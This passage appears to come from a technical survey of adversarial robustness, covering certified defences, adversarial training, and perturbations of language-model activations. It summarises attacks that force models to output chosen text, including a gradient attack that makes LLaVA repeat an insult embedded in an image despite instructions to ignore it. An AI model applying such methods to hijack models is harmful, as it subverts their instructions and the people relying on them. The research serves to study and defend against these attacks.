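Non-robust features and superposition can be compatible explanations. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) used the same kind of toy network with 100 features, 30 strong and 70 weak, with the weak ones standing in for non-robust features. Training on attacked inputs made the network drop exactly those 70 at every level of sparsity tested, so it had fewer features to store and needed less superposition. At the two highest levels of sparsity, ordinary training dropped none.

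The result is clean largely because of the experiment's design. Elimadi set the attack budget at a tenth of the average input's norm, which comes mostly from the strong features. That budget is roughly 1, while a weak feature never exceeds 0.2, so an attacker could easily erase or fake any weak feature. The network also reconstructs its inputs instead of classifying them. The experiment shows that non-robust features can lead to superposition, but nobody has yet traced this process in a real image classifier.

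### Why gradient training can favour fragile networks

Neither explanation fully accounts for cases where training produces a fragile network even though a robust one would fit the same data. In several theorems, the cause is implicit bias, the tendency of a training method to arrive at particular solutions among the many that fit.

*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) considers ReLU networks with one hidden layer. It assumes the logistic or exponential loss and gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. If the training loss falls to zero, earlier theorems show that the weights θ approach, in direction, a candidate solution to this problem:

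minimise ‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ f(xᵢ; θ) ≥ 1 for every training example i

In a linear classifier, the smallest weights that give every training example at least the required score also put the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples, because that distance is the score divided by the norm of the weights. With a hidden layer, keeping the weights small can conflict with keeping the boundary far from the examples. Under the paper's assumptions about the training data, every solution that meets the standard first-order conditions for an optimum is non-robust, however wide the network, even though robust networks exist.

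*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) proves a related result for data in clusters whose centres are nearly perpendicular. On such data, gradient flow leads to two-layer ReLU networks that classify new examples well but whose predictions change under small L2 perturbations. Robust networks that fit the same data exist here too, so high accuracy on unperturbed examples does not show that training has found one.

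In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) find that when the cluster centres are exactly perpendicular, each hidden neuron learns an average of several centres instead of learning just one. A simple linear version shows how this makes the network vulnerable. Suppose there are 50 clusters in 3,072 dimensions, with each centre √3,072, or about 55, from the origin. If a classifier adds up the centres of one class and subtracts those of the other, a perturbation of length √(3,072/50), or about 7.8, is enough to change its answer at a cluster's centre. A classifier that picks the nearest centre withstands any perturbation shorter than 39. The attacker needs to move only 1.1 along the direction of each of the 50 centres, because the averaging classifier adds up all the small changes, much as interference adds up in superposition.

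The same work proves that a two-layer network can reach optimal robustness if its training labels identify the individual clusters instead of just the two classes. Photographs rarely come with such labels and don't fall into neat perpendicular clusters. The theorems also don't cover deep networks. The bias also depends on the activation function. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (2026) describes a proof by Min and Vidal that, for shallow networks trained on clustered data, replacing ReLU with a polynomial version leads gradient flow to a robust solution.

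## When a small change is guaranteed or trained to be harmless

Ordinary training can miss robust networks that would fit the same data, so researchers have tried to produce them deliberately. One approach limits how strongly a network can respond to any change, which gives a mathematical guarantee that a small enough change is harmless. Another trains the network on attacked images, which gives no guarantee but usually leads to higher accuracy under attack.

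### The largest gain a network can have

A function f is Lipschitz if some number L satisfies

‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ L‖δ‖

for every input x and every perturbation δ. The smallest such L is the Lipschitz constant, which is the largest gain f has in any direction at any input. If L is 3, a perturbation of length 0.1 cannot move the output by more than 0.3. When L is known and small enough, a small norm really does guarantee a small effect.

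For a layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix, L is the matrix's largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector. ReLU has an L of 1, because replacing negative values with zero never moves two values further apart. Computing L exactly for a whole network is NP-hard, as *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) notes, so researchers usually multiply the L values of the layers instead. Ten layers that each have an L of at most 2 can enlarge a perturbation by a factor of at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

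This bound is correct but often far too high. Suppose one layer doubles the first entry of a vector and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite. Each has a gain of 2, but together they leave every vector unchanged. Ten such layers in alternation have a true gain of 1, but the product of their individual gains is 1,024. In a trained network, the directions one layer stretches most are rarely the ones the next layer stretches most, so the product can overstate the gain more with every added layer.

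The method can fail altogether for transformers. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) write in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on these methods, that standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. Attention multiplies its input by weights that it computes from the same input, so its gain has no upper limit across all possible inputs, though it is finite near any particular one. Researchers have designed Lipschitz versions of attention, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with guarantees comparable to those of convolutional networks.

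### From a margin to a guarantee

A known L turns a classifier's margin into a distance within which the label cannot change. Suppose a perturbation of length ε changes the correct class's logit by a and a rival's logit by b. The whole list of logits then moves by at least √(a² + b²), which cannot exceed Lε. The margin falls furthest when the correct logit drops and the rival rises by the same amount, Lε/√2 each, for a total of √2·L·ε. The label is therefore safe whenever

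margin > √2 · L · ε

No perturbation shorter than margin / (√2·L) can flip the label. This length is the certified radius, and computing it takes a single forward pass.

The cat picture has a margin of 1.8. With the product bound of 1,024 for L, its certified radius is 0.0012, about 170 times smaller than the change of 0.21 that flips the label. If we could show that L is at most 10, the certified radius would be 0.13.

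Brau and colleagues show that a margin means little without the gain. An ordinary ResNet-56 gives one CIFAR-10 picture a margin of 10.2, but a change of about 0.07 can reduce that margin to zero. A network built to have an L of 1 is guaranteed to keep its label for the same picture under any change up to about 0.24. By the formula above, that guarantee requires a margin of only 0.34, a thirtieth of the ResNet's.

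### Building networks with a known gain

If every layer has an L of 1, the product is 1 however deep the network is. Designers usually achieve this with orthogonal weight matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. Because such layers don't shrink the differences between pictures, they also avoid reducing the margins.

An early method added a training penalty that pushes the weights towards orthogonality, but they become only approximately orthogonal, so the guarantee is not strict. Most later methods compute orthogonal weights from unrestricted parameters, which ensures the constraint always holds but takes extra computation. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) updates the orthogonal matrices directly and replaces convolutions with a step that shifts parts of the activation to neighbouring positions. These changes made it practical to train networks with up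 to two billion parameters, when most earlier networks of this type had at most 32 million.

A network with a Lipschitz constant L of 1 can have certified radii close to zero if its margins are tiny. Training therefore uses a loss that rewards margins above √2·ε, where ε is the chosen radius.

### Guarantees from noisy copies

Randomized smoothing provides a guarantee for any classifier without examining its layers. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave the method its current form:

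1. Make many copies of the picture and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value.
2. Classify each noisy copy with an existing network, the base classifier.
3. Return the class that gets the most votes.

The result is a new, smoothed classifier whose answer is the vote. Suppose the winning class would receive a share p of the votes, more than half, if the number of copies were unlimited. The vote then stays the same under every perturbation with an L2 norm below

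R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ again converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. This is the simpler of two versions of the formula. The other gives a larger radius when the remaining votes are split among several classes.

To prove this, Cohen and colleagues looked for the base classifier that would lose votes fastest as the picture moves. That classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the perturbation. If a share p of the noisy copies keep their label, the boundary is σΦ⁻¹(p) away, which is Ford and colleagues' formula for noise errors with an error rate of 1 − p. The vote falls to one half only when the picture has moved that full distance and reached the boundary. No other base classifier can lose its majority sooner, so the radius holds for all of them.

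Suppose that with σ = 0.5, the base classifier labels 90,000 of 100,000 noisy copies of an ImageNet picture "cat". Allowing a 0.1% chance of error, we can conclude that p is at least 0.897. Since Φ⁻¹(0.897) is about 1.265, the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.265, or 0.63. The noise on each copy is about 194 long, nearly as long as the average picture, at 197. The guarantee therefore requires noise about 300 times as long as the certified radius.

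The guarantee covers only the vote, and the base classifier may still flip under a perturbation much shorter than 0.63. The vote is stable because a small change to the picture hardly changes which noisy copies the base classifier receives. Φ⁻¹(p) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ with respect to the picture, even if the base classifier's own constant is enormous.

The guarantee takes a lot of computation, and the number of copies limits its radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the certified radius is only about 3.8σ, because a finite sample cannot prove that p is exactly 1. Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet picture, compared with 0.15 seconds and 100 copies to label one without a certified radius.

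More noise allows a larger certified radius but also hides the details that distinguish the classes. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) found in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* that the best noise level varies widely from picture to picture. They use one smoothed model to choose the level for each picture and another to classify it, and the certified radius is the smaller of the two models' radii. On CIFAR-10, their method's certified accuracy at a radius of 0.75 was a fifth higher than that of earlier methods that adapt the noise, and it took about 60% more computation than standard smoothing.

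The base classifier must also work on very noisy pictures. Cohen and colleagues trained it on such pictures, while many recent methods first clean each noisy copy with a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise. The cleaned picture can differ from the original in ways that mislead the classifier. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes a search for noise that makes the cleaned pictures especially misleading, and trains the classifier on those pictures. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a single network to classify noisy pictures directly. On ImageNet, the network's certified accuracy was 5.3% higher on average than an earlier diffusion method's, with about 85 times less computation.

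### How large the guaranteed changes are

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly with a guarantee that no change within a given radius will alter the label. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) identifies smoothing and Lipschitz networks as the leading methods for L2 guarantees. The table gives some of the strongest recent results for each.

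| Dataset | Method | L2 radius | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Lipschitz network | 0.14 | 81.7% | 92.7% | Hu and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | Lipschitz network | 0.42 | 55.8% | 92.7% | Hu and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | Smoothing | 0.5 | 62.8% | 75.2% | Hedayatnia and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | Smoothing | 1.0 | 46.6% | 75.2% | Hedayatnia and colleagues |
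| ImageNet | Lipschitz network | 0.14 | 41.2% | 57.0% | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet | Lipschitz network | 1.0 | 22.4% | 41.0% | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet | Smoothing | 1.0 | 64% | 79% | Hedayatnia and colleagues |
| ImageNet | Smoothing | 3.0 | 29% | 68% | Hedayatnia and colleagues |

Smoothing has improved a lot since 2019, when Cohen and colleagues certified 37% of ImageNet pictures at a radius of 1.0. It now leads Lipschitz networks on ImageNet by more than 40 percentage points at that radius. Hedayatnia and colleagues ran certification on only 100 ImageNet pictures, so their result is uncertain by about nine points either way, but the gap is much larger than that. Part of it may come from the large pretrained models they used. On CIFAR-10, smoothing also does better at larger radii, but the Lipschitz network is much more accurate on clean pictures and needs only one forward pass.

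These radii are small compared with the budgets attackers use. An L2 radius of 1.0 is about half a percent of the average ImageNet image's L2 norm. To cover the usual L∞ budgets, an L2 guarantee would need a radius of 6.1 on ImageNet and 1.74 on CIFAR-10.

Smoothing's guarantees hold only with high probability, whereas those of Lipschitz networks are exact in theory. In practice, computers round their calculations, which can make the certificates wrong. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, constructed counterexamples to certificates from a formally verified program whose proof assumed exact arithmetic. An attacker who controls the weights could make the program issue false certificates for ordinary test images. Murray's method adds a separate bound on the rounding error. Programming errors can also invalidate certificates. Brau and colleagues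 describe flaws in one published certifier that let it certify 98.42% of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, although many adversarial examples existed within that distance.

### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training looks for weights θ that keep the loss low even under the worst perturbation within the budget. Madry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem:

minimise over θ: the average over training images of [ the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

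Here x is a training image and y is its correct label. To find the inner maximum, an attack such as PGD searches for the perturbations that raise the loss most on each batch of images. Training then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on those perturbed images, and the attack runs again on the next batch, using the updated network. With ten PGD steps per image, this takes roughly eleven times the computation of ordinary training.

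Adversarial training gives no guarantee because PGD only approximates the inner maximum, so the true worst-case loss may be higher than the loss that training reduces. If the attack used in training is too weak, training can fail to make the network robust, as happened with Madry and colleagues' FGSM-trained network. Researchers therefore have to measure robustness afterwards with strong attacks such as AutoAttack.

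Bunzel calculated how much clean accuracy the RobustBench models lose in exchange for robustness. The table shows the average loss, in percentage points, for models published up to 2024. The loss is measured against the best ordinary classifier and against an ordinary classifier with the same or a similar design.

| Dataset and budget | Models | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Cost against best | Cost against similar design |
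|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 29.5 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 17.9 | 8.5 |

Comparing classifiers with similar designs isolates the effect of adversarial training better than comparing against the best ordinary classifiers, which often use newer designs or more data. But about half of the matches are approximate. With exact matches only, the average drop in accuracy ranges from 4.0 to 14.0 points. The drop is more than twice as large on CIFAR-100 as on CIFAR-10, which has pictures of the same size but 10 classes instead of 100.

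Robust models do not always lose this much accuracy on clean images. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 trail the best ordinary classifier by 5.9 points on average, about half the average gap for all 98. The smallest gap was 4.3 points, for a system that combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one. A robust network should lose some accuracy if Ilyas and colleagues are right that non-robust features help classify clean images, since it has to give up some of those features.

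### What more data, larger models and more reasoning add

More training images help, but with diminishing returns. According to Brau and colleagues, Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 2024 by training on 300 million images from a diffusion model, using more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Brau and colleagues still called this the state of the art in October 2026, which suggests slow progress. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that robust accuracy would level off at about 90%, and that reaching this with their methods would take around 10³⁰ operations, about a billion times as many.

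More training data also raises certified accuracy. Doubling the training set added about five percentage points in one CIFAR-10 study described by Brau and colleagues. Larger models need the extra data. When Hu and colleagues enlarged their CIFAR-10 network from 64 to 256 million parameters without adding data, clean accuracy rose from 81.5% to 85.0%, but certified accuracy at a radius of 0.42 fell from 45.9% to 43.3%. They attribute such declines to overfitting. When they added generated images to the training data, the larger network reached 54.9% at that radius. On ImageNet, doubling the model from one to two billion parameters raised certified accuracy at a radius of 1.0 by only 1.3 points.

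For attacks without a norm limit, model size appears to matter more than the amount of training data. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 image models on altered pictures, including some with coloured masks or a changed artistic style. Ten times as much training data lowered the attacks' success rate by 3.2 percentage points on average, and ten times as many parameters lowered it by 13.4. Larger models also tended to have more training data, so these figures don't fully separate the two effects.

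More computation when answering seems to help mainly models that are already fairly robust. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of LLaVA, an open model that answers questions about images. The researchers asked each version to describe a picture and ignore any text in it, while using a PGD attack to try to make it repeat an insult written in the picture. The attack succeeded on the ordinary version within 300 steps. For a version with extensive adversarial training, the instruction raised the attack's loss after 300 steps from 12.4 to 21.1, which means the insult became much less likely. Each setting had only two runs.

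McDonald and colleagues found the same pattern with reasoning. Longer reasoning made InternVL 3.5, another open model, only slightly more robust until they fine-tuned its image-processing part on attacked pictures. Longer reasoning then helped substantially. In their explanation, reasoning can help a model resist an attack only if the model still represents the attacked picture well enough to follow instructions about it. Nie and colleagues' results for GPT and Claude models fit this explanation.

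### Changes that alter what people see

All these methods assume that perturbations within the budget leave the true label unchanged, which is not always correct. Closing the gaps in a handwritten "3" to make an "8" might take a dozen white pixels, a change with an L2 norm of about 3.5. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.2 in a random pattern has a larger L2 norm, 5.6, but leaves the digit readable. Any L2 budget large enough to allow the random pattern therefore also allows the change that turns the "3" into an "8".

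If a budget includes changes that alter the class people see, robustness causes mistakes. A certificate guarantees that the label stays the same, whether or not it is correct. A classifier certified to a radius of 4 around the "3" must therefore still answer "3" when a change within that radius makes people see an "8". Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated this in 2020 with small perturbations that changed the class people saw, while networks with certified robustness provably kept their original answer.

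The same problem may limit the robust accuracy that any network can reach. According to Zimmerli and colleagues, Bartoldson and colleagues put the ceiling near 90%, partly because some attacked CIFAR-10 pictures also fool people. Some of the remaining errors are therefore not clearly failures of the network. But the strongest model in Bunzel's data reaches 75.28%, well below that ceiling.

Attacks on very robust models can also change the picture so that the wrong answer becomes more reasonable. McDonald and colleagues used PGD to make LLaVA models describe a football as a cube. A noise-like pattern was enough to fool the ordinary model, and the ball still looked round. The successful attack on the most robust version made the ball look box-like. When the prompt also told that version to trust a sentence describing the ball as round, the attack needed many more steps and produced a more convincing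 cube.

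## Small changes made directly to a network's activations

Researchers also add perturbations directly to activations, mostly in language models. They can't change a word by 1%, but they can change the vector that represents it inside the model by any amount.

The researcher runs the model on a text up to some layer, takes the activation x of one token and replaces it:

x ← x + αd

Here d is a direction of length 1 and α is the length of the perturbation. The remaining layers then run as usual. To measure the effect, researchers usually compare the next-token probabilities p from the normal run with the probabilities q after the change, using the KL divergence:

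KL = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The sum runs over every token in the vocabulary and is zero if the predicted probabilities don't change. If the probability of the most likely token falls from 90% to about 42% and all the others rise in proportion, the KL divergence is 0.5.

### Why length means little without the layer

A perturbation of length 1 can be large in an early layer and negligible in a late one, because the residual stream's norm grows as layers add to it. In *LayerRoPE*, Srivastava and Kanan (2026) describe growth by orders of magnitude from the first layer to the last. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) explains that if each layer adds an independent vector of length 1, the sum after L layers has a typical length of √L. The next layer has to add a vector of about that length to overwrite the existing sum, so the layers' outputs tend to grow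 too.

Most transformers also normalize the stream before each layer uses it. RMSNorm, a common method, rescales the vector to a fixed length of √D, where D is its number of entries:

y = √D · x / ‖x‖

*Chaos in reason* (2026) shows that this step removes the part of a small perturbation δ that lies along x and multiplies the rest by √D / ‖x‖. Suppose D is 1,024, so that y has a norm of 32, and δ has a norm of 1 and is perpendicular to x. Then y changes by 1.6 if x has a norm of 20, but by only 0.16 if x has a norm of 200. A perturbation along x has almost no effect on y in either case.

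The same arithmetic applies to updates from the model's own layers. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) notes that an update that substantially rotates a small-norm residual stream hardly affects a large-norm one. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) found a case where normalization itself weakened a perturbation. The researchers trained steering vectors (fixed vectors added to activations to change a model's behaviour) for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Vectors at layers 23 and 24 worked less well than those at neighbouring layers, but performance largely recovered when the researchers trained one for the point just after layer 25's normalization step.

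Dividing the length of δ by the norm of x is therefore better than using the raw length, but it doesn't account for the normalization step's learned weights, which multiply each entry after the vector is rescaled. In the 16 language models that Srivastava and Kanan studied, these weights grew with depth and their pattern changed from layer to layer. Two perturbations with the same relative size can therefore reach the next layer at different strengths.

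### Rotating an activation and rescaling it

Vardhan and Sai Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, measured how much the part along x matters. They used Pythia-410M, a small open language model whose activations have 1,024 entries and, in the middle layers, a norm of about 15 to 25. For every token at each of eight middle layers, they moved the activation by a fixed L2 distance in two ways. One changed the activation's norm without turning it, and the other turned it towards a random perpendicular direction without changing its norm. The table shows how much the model's loss rose from its normal value of 4.1.

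| Length of the change | Loss increase from rescaling | Loss increase from rotating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.368 |
| 5 | 0.700 | 3.757 |
| 20 | 5.433 | 7.750 |

For a change of length 1, about 5% of an activation's norm, rotating the activation did about 40 times as much damage as rescaling it. Normalization explains most of that gap, since it removes most of the effect of a pure change of length. Some effect remains because later layers add their outputs to a stream that is longer or shorter than they were trained for. The gap narrows for larger changes, partly because the loss cannot get much worse once the predictions are useless.

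On grammar, however, rescaling did more damage than rotating. Vardhan and Sai Teja tested whether the model preferred sentences with correct subject-verb agreement, which it normally did 89.5% of the time. Rescaling by a distance of 5 cut this to 69.1%, while rotating by the same distance cut it only to 87.9%. A perturbation that has little effect on average loss can therefore seriously damage a particular ability. The pattern was also different in models that use RMSNorm instead of Pythia's LayerNorm, so the factor of 40 does not apply to every model. Even so, *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) also reports that direction generally matters more than magnitude.

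### One activation can dictate a hundred tokens

Random rotations make a model's predictions worse, but they don't make it produce any particular text. In *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, Fort (2023) searched for perturbations that make a model continue a random text with a random target sequence of tokens. The attack changes the activations of the first few tokens immediately after the embedding layer, which turns each token into its initial vector. To find the perturbation, Fort followed the gradient of the loss on the target sequence for 300 steps.

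Short targets were easy and long ones were not. Fort defined t_max as the target length at which the model predicted half of the tokens correctly, and found that it grew in proportion to the number of activations under the attacker's control, a:

t_max = κ · a

The constant κ is the number of output tokens that one activation can control. In Pythia-1.4B, κ was about 128, and controlling eight activations was enough to control about 910 tokens. The value of t_max halved if the attacker could change only half the entries of an activation, or if one perturbation had to work on two texts with different targets.

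Fort explains the law by counting bits. An activation in Pythia-1.4B has 2,048 entries of 16 bits each, or 32,768 bits. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of about 50,000 takes 15.6 bits, so 128 tokens take about 2,000 bits. The attacker therefore needs about 16 input bits for every output bit. The extended version of the paper, *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens* (Fort, 2025), gives these figures for several models.

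| Model | Entries per activation | Output tokens per activation (κ) | Input bits per output bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 24 | 22 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 70 | 15 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 128 | 16 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 105 | 25 |
| Phi-1 | 2,048 | 43 | 49 |
| Phi-1.5 | 2,048 | 78 | 27 |

Fort describes the number of activation bits needed to control one output bit as remarkably stable, at 16 to 25. That is roughly right for the Pythia models, but less so for the others. Phi-1 and Phi-1.5 have the same size and number of entries, but one needs nearly twice as many bits as the other. The evidence supports proportional growth of t_max within each model better than it supports a single constant for all of them.

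In Pythia-70M, placing up to 100 unrelated tokens between the attacked activation and the target did not weaken the attack, and with 2,000 tokens in between, one activation still controlled about eight output tokens. Replacing input tokens was much weaker than editing activations, requiring about eight replaced tokens to control one output token. But a token carries far fewer bits than an activation, so replacing tokens was more efficient per bit, requiring about 8 input bits to control one output bit, compared with 22 for activations.

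These results don't show that small changes are enough. Fort set no limit on the perturbation's norm and did not report its size relative to the activation. One published example makes the model complete "1 + 2 =" with "turtle" by changing 25 of the 1,024 entries in a token's first vector. The largest single change is 8.2, and the L2 norm of the whole perturbation is about 17.7. The example must come from Pythia-410M, the only model in the study whose activations have 1,024 entries, and those activations reach norms of 15 to 25 only in the middle layers. Norms usually grow with depth, so the perturbation was probably larger than the vector it changed.

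The search method also tends to produce large perturbations. Its first step moves nearly every entry by 0.1, which gives a length of 3.2 if the attacker controls all 1,024 entries. Fort's results show how much an attacker can do with many dimensions and no limit on the perturbation's norm. They support the idea, familiar from images, that attacks are easy when the attacker controls many more dimensions than the output has. Researchers would need to repeat the experiment with a limit set relative to the activation's norm to learn whether a small perturbation could do the same.

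### Plateaus around ordinary activations

In random directions, even large changes can have very little effect. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, took the last token's 768-entry activations from near the start of GPT-2 small and rotated each one towards a random direction, keeping its norm fixed. The KL divergence barely changed until the angle reached about 40°, then rose. They call the flat stretch an activation plateau.

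Rotating an activation by 40° moves it by 68% of its length, while attacks flip ordinary image classifiers with changes of a few percent or less.

The plateau depends on the starting point. Heimersheim and Mendel also started from artificial activations, drawn at random with the same mean and covariance as real ones, and the output began to change immediately. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, built more realistic artificial activations by combining features from a sparse autoencoder. These had plateaus, but weaker ones than real activations. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, found that plateaus emerge during training and become more sharply defined with further training and in larger models.

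A small further change has a large effect at the edge of a plateau. In *Activation Plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) gradually moved an activation in GPT-2 Large from its value for one sentence to its value for another, such as from "The house was big" to "The house was in". For some pairs of sentences, the output stayed close to the first prediction for much of the way, switched rapidly, and then stayed close to the second. For other pairs, the output changed at a fairly steady rate, with no sharp boundary.

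They traced the effect to the MLPs. Holding the MLP outputs fixed removed the plateaus, while holding the attention outputs fixed hardly changed them. They also found plateaus in a version of the model without LayerNorm, although that version had been fine-tuned from a model with LayerNorm. The MLPs' gain was low on the plateaus and rose sharply at the boundaries. Modest differences in gain multiply over many layers. Thirty layers that each shrink a perturbation by 10% leave 4% of it, while thirty that each enlarge it by 10% make it 17 times as long. This fits their finding that plateaus become flatter, and boundaries sharper, with each layer between the change and the measurement.

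It may also explain an apparent conflict with Vardhan and Sai Teja, who found that random rotations of about 5% did clear damage. They changed every token at eight middle layers, so the changes could add up, and fewer layers remained to shrink them. Heimersheim and Mendel changed one token once, near the start. A plateau measured in one place is therefore weak evidence about changes made elsewhere or in many places at once.

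### The error-correction hypothesis

Heimersheim and Mendel tested for plateaus because of a theory about superposition. In this theory, interference between features could build up over many layers until it obscures the features that are present, so the network needs some way to suppress it. A neuron that responds only when a feature's reading exceeds a threshold would do this, because smaller disturbances would disappear at that layer.

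A perturbation of length 5 in a random direction in 768 dimensions typically changes each feature's reading by 5/√768, or about 0.18. If a reading must rise by 1 to cross the threshold, it is very unlikely that any will cross it, even with 20,000 features. If the whole perturbation points along a single feature, that feature's reading rises by 5, far past the threshold. The theory therefore predicts that plateaus exist and that they end sooner in feature directions.

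Heimersheim and Mendel tested the second prediction by moving activations towards other real activations, which should differ from the original in a limited number of features. The plateaus in these directions ended sooner, as predicted. But Heimersheim became less confident in this comparison after *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) found that it was distorted because both sets of directions were computed by subtracting the original activation.

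Lawrence, a commenter on the original post, objected that plateaus don't require superposition. Similar texts produce slightly different activations and usually need the same prediction, so any model that performs well must tolerate small variations around real activations. Random directions would also have little effect in any model that stores information along particular directions, because a random direction is nearly perpendicular to all of them. Heimersheim agreed that the results could not establish superposition, but replied that Lawrence had described what a good model does, not how it does it. That seems right, though the mechanism could be an ordinary threshold in the MLPs, unrelated to interference.

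Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, designed a more specific test. They estimated feature directions from pairs of texts that differ in one respect, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They then rotated activations towards one such direction, or towards a mixture of two, and recorded the angle at which the plateau ended. They modelled the response as depending on

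Σ wᵢ |fᵢ · δ|ᵖ

where the fᵢ are the candidate directions and the wᵢ are their sensitivities. If p is 2, a mixture of two equally sensitive directions ends the plateau at the same length as either one alone. If p is larger, the mixture has to go further, as it would if each feature had its own threshold.

In Gemma-2-9B, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found an average p of 2.42 for these directions and 2.28 for frequently active sparse-autoencoder features. Three control sets, including random directions, averaged between 2.03 and 2.05. The result for the text-pair directions also held in five other models. Gradually rotating those directions towards random ones lowered p towards 2.

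The effect is consistent but modest. At p = 2.42, an equal mixture of two equally sensitive directions has to be only about 6% longer than either direction alone to reach the threshold, compared with 41% if the thresholds were completely independent. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that imperfect estimates of the true features lower the measured p, and their tests on a toy network with known features support this. They also accept that plateaus may reflect a general robustness learned in training, or that later layers may tend to move unusual activations back towards ordinary ones.

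### Equal lengths with very different effects

Responses varied much more among single directions than between directions and their mixtures. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that the KL response varied by a factor of up to about 70 between the least and most responsive directions, even though every rotation kept the activation's norm fixed. In *Finding features in Transformers* (2026), random directions needed far larger perturbations than directions built from pairs of texts to produce a similar response.

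In *Features that Make a Difference*, Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) tested how well a perturbation's norm predicts its effect. They added random perturbations to MLP outputs in GPT-2 and measured the change in the model's loss, which generally correlated only weakly with the norm. Some short perturbations did a lot of damage while some long ones did almost none, and the effect varied by up to three orders of magnitude depending on the direction.

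Much of that thousandfold range comes from directions with almost no effect, so it does not mean that some random directions are a thousand times as harmful as a typical one. Even if the loss were perfectly linear, the effect of a random perturbation would be proportional to its cosine with the gradient, which is sometimes very close to zero. A direction at the 99th percentile would then have about 200 times the effect of one at the 1st. The range explains why the norm predicts so little. Within each group of perturbations that Olmo and colleagues compared, the norms varied by a factor of at most 14, so differences in direction could easily hide the effect of the norm.

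The linear approximation of the change in loss, |∇loss(x) · δ|, depends on the perturbation's direction as well as its size. Olmo and colleagues found that this estimate generally correlated with the actual change in loss more strongly than the norm did, and predicted it well for perturbations of moderate size. It worked best for small perturbations and in later layers, where fewer nonlinear steps remain. They used the estimate to train a sparse autoencoder that favours features with a large expected effect on the loss. Its reconstruction errors were about as large as those of a standard autoencoder, but they raised the model's loss slightly less.

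Olmo and colleagues acknowledge that plateaus limit the estimate. On a very flat plateau, the gradient can be close to zero even in a direction where a longer perturbation would matter a great deal. The gradient would then correctly predict that a small change is harmless, but it wouldn't measure how close the boundary is. Several small signals that are harmless one at a time could cross that boundary together.

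A plateau is a good reason to ignore some small signals. Later layers will probably suppress a perturbation that resembles random noise, starts from a real activation and stays well inside the plateau. A trained component's output is less likely to resemble random noise, because training shaped both the component and the layers that use its output. The output vector may be short and still point in one of the directions to which those layers respond most strongly, so a wide plateau in random directions is not enough reason to dismiss it.

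## The effect of small reconstruction errors in sparse autoencoders

When a sparse autoencoder (SAE) rebuilds a language model's activation from learned features, it leaves an error vector, which researchers often ignore because it is small. People can often label the features but not the error. Anyone who explains a model through its features alone assumes that the error hardly matters.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

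An SAE is a small network that researchers train on the activations at one place in a model. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, write the general form for an activation x as

z = σ(W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc)

SAE(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

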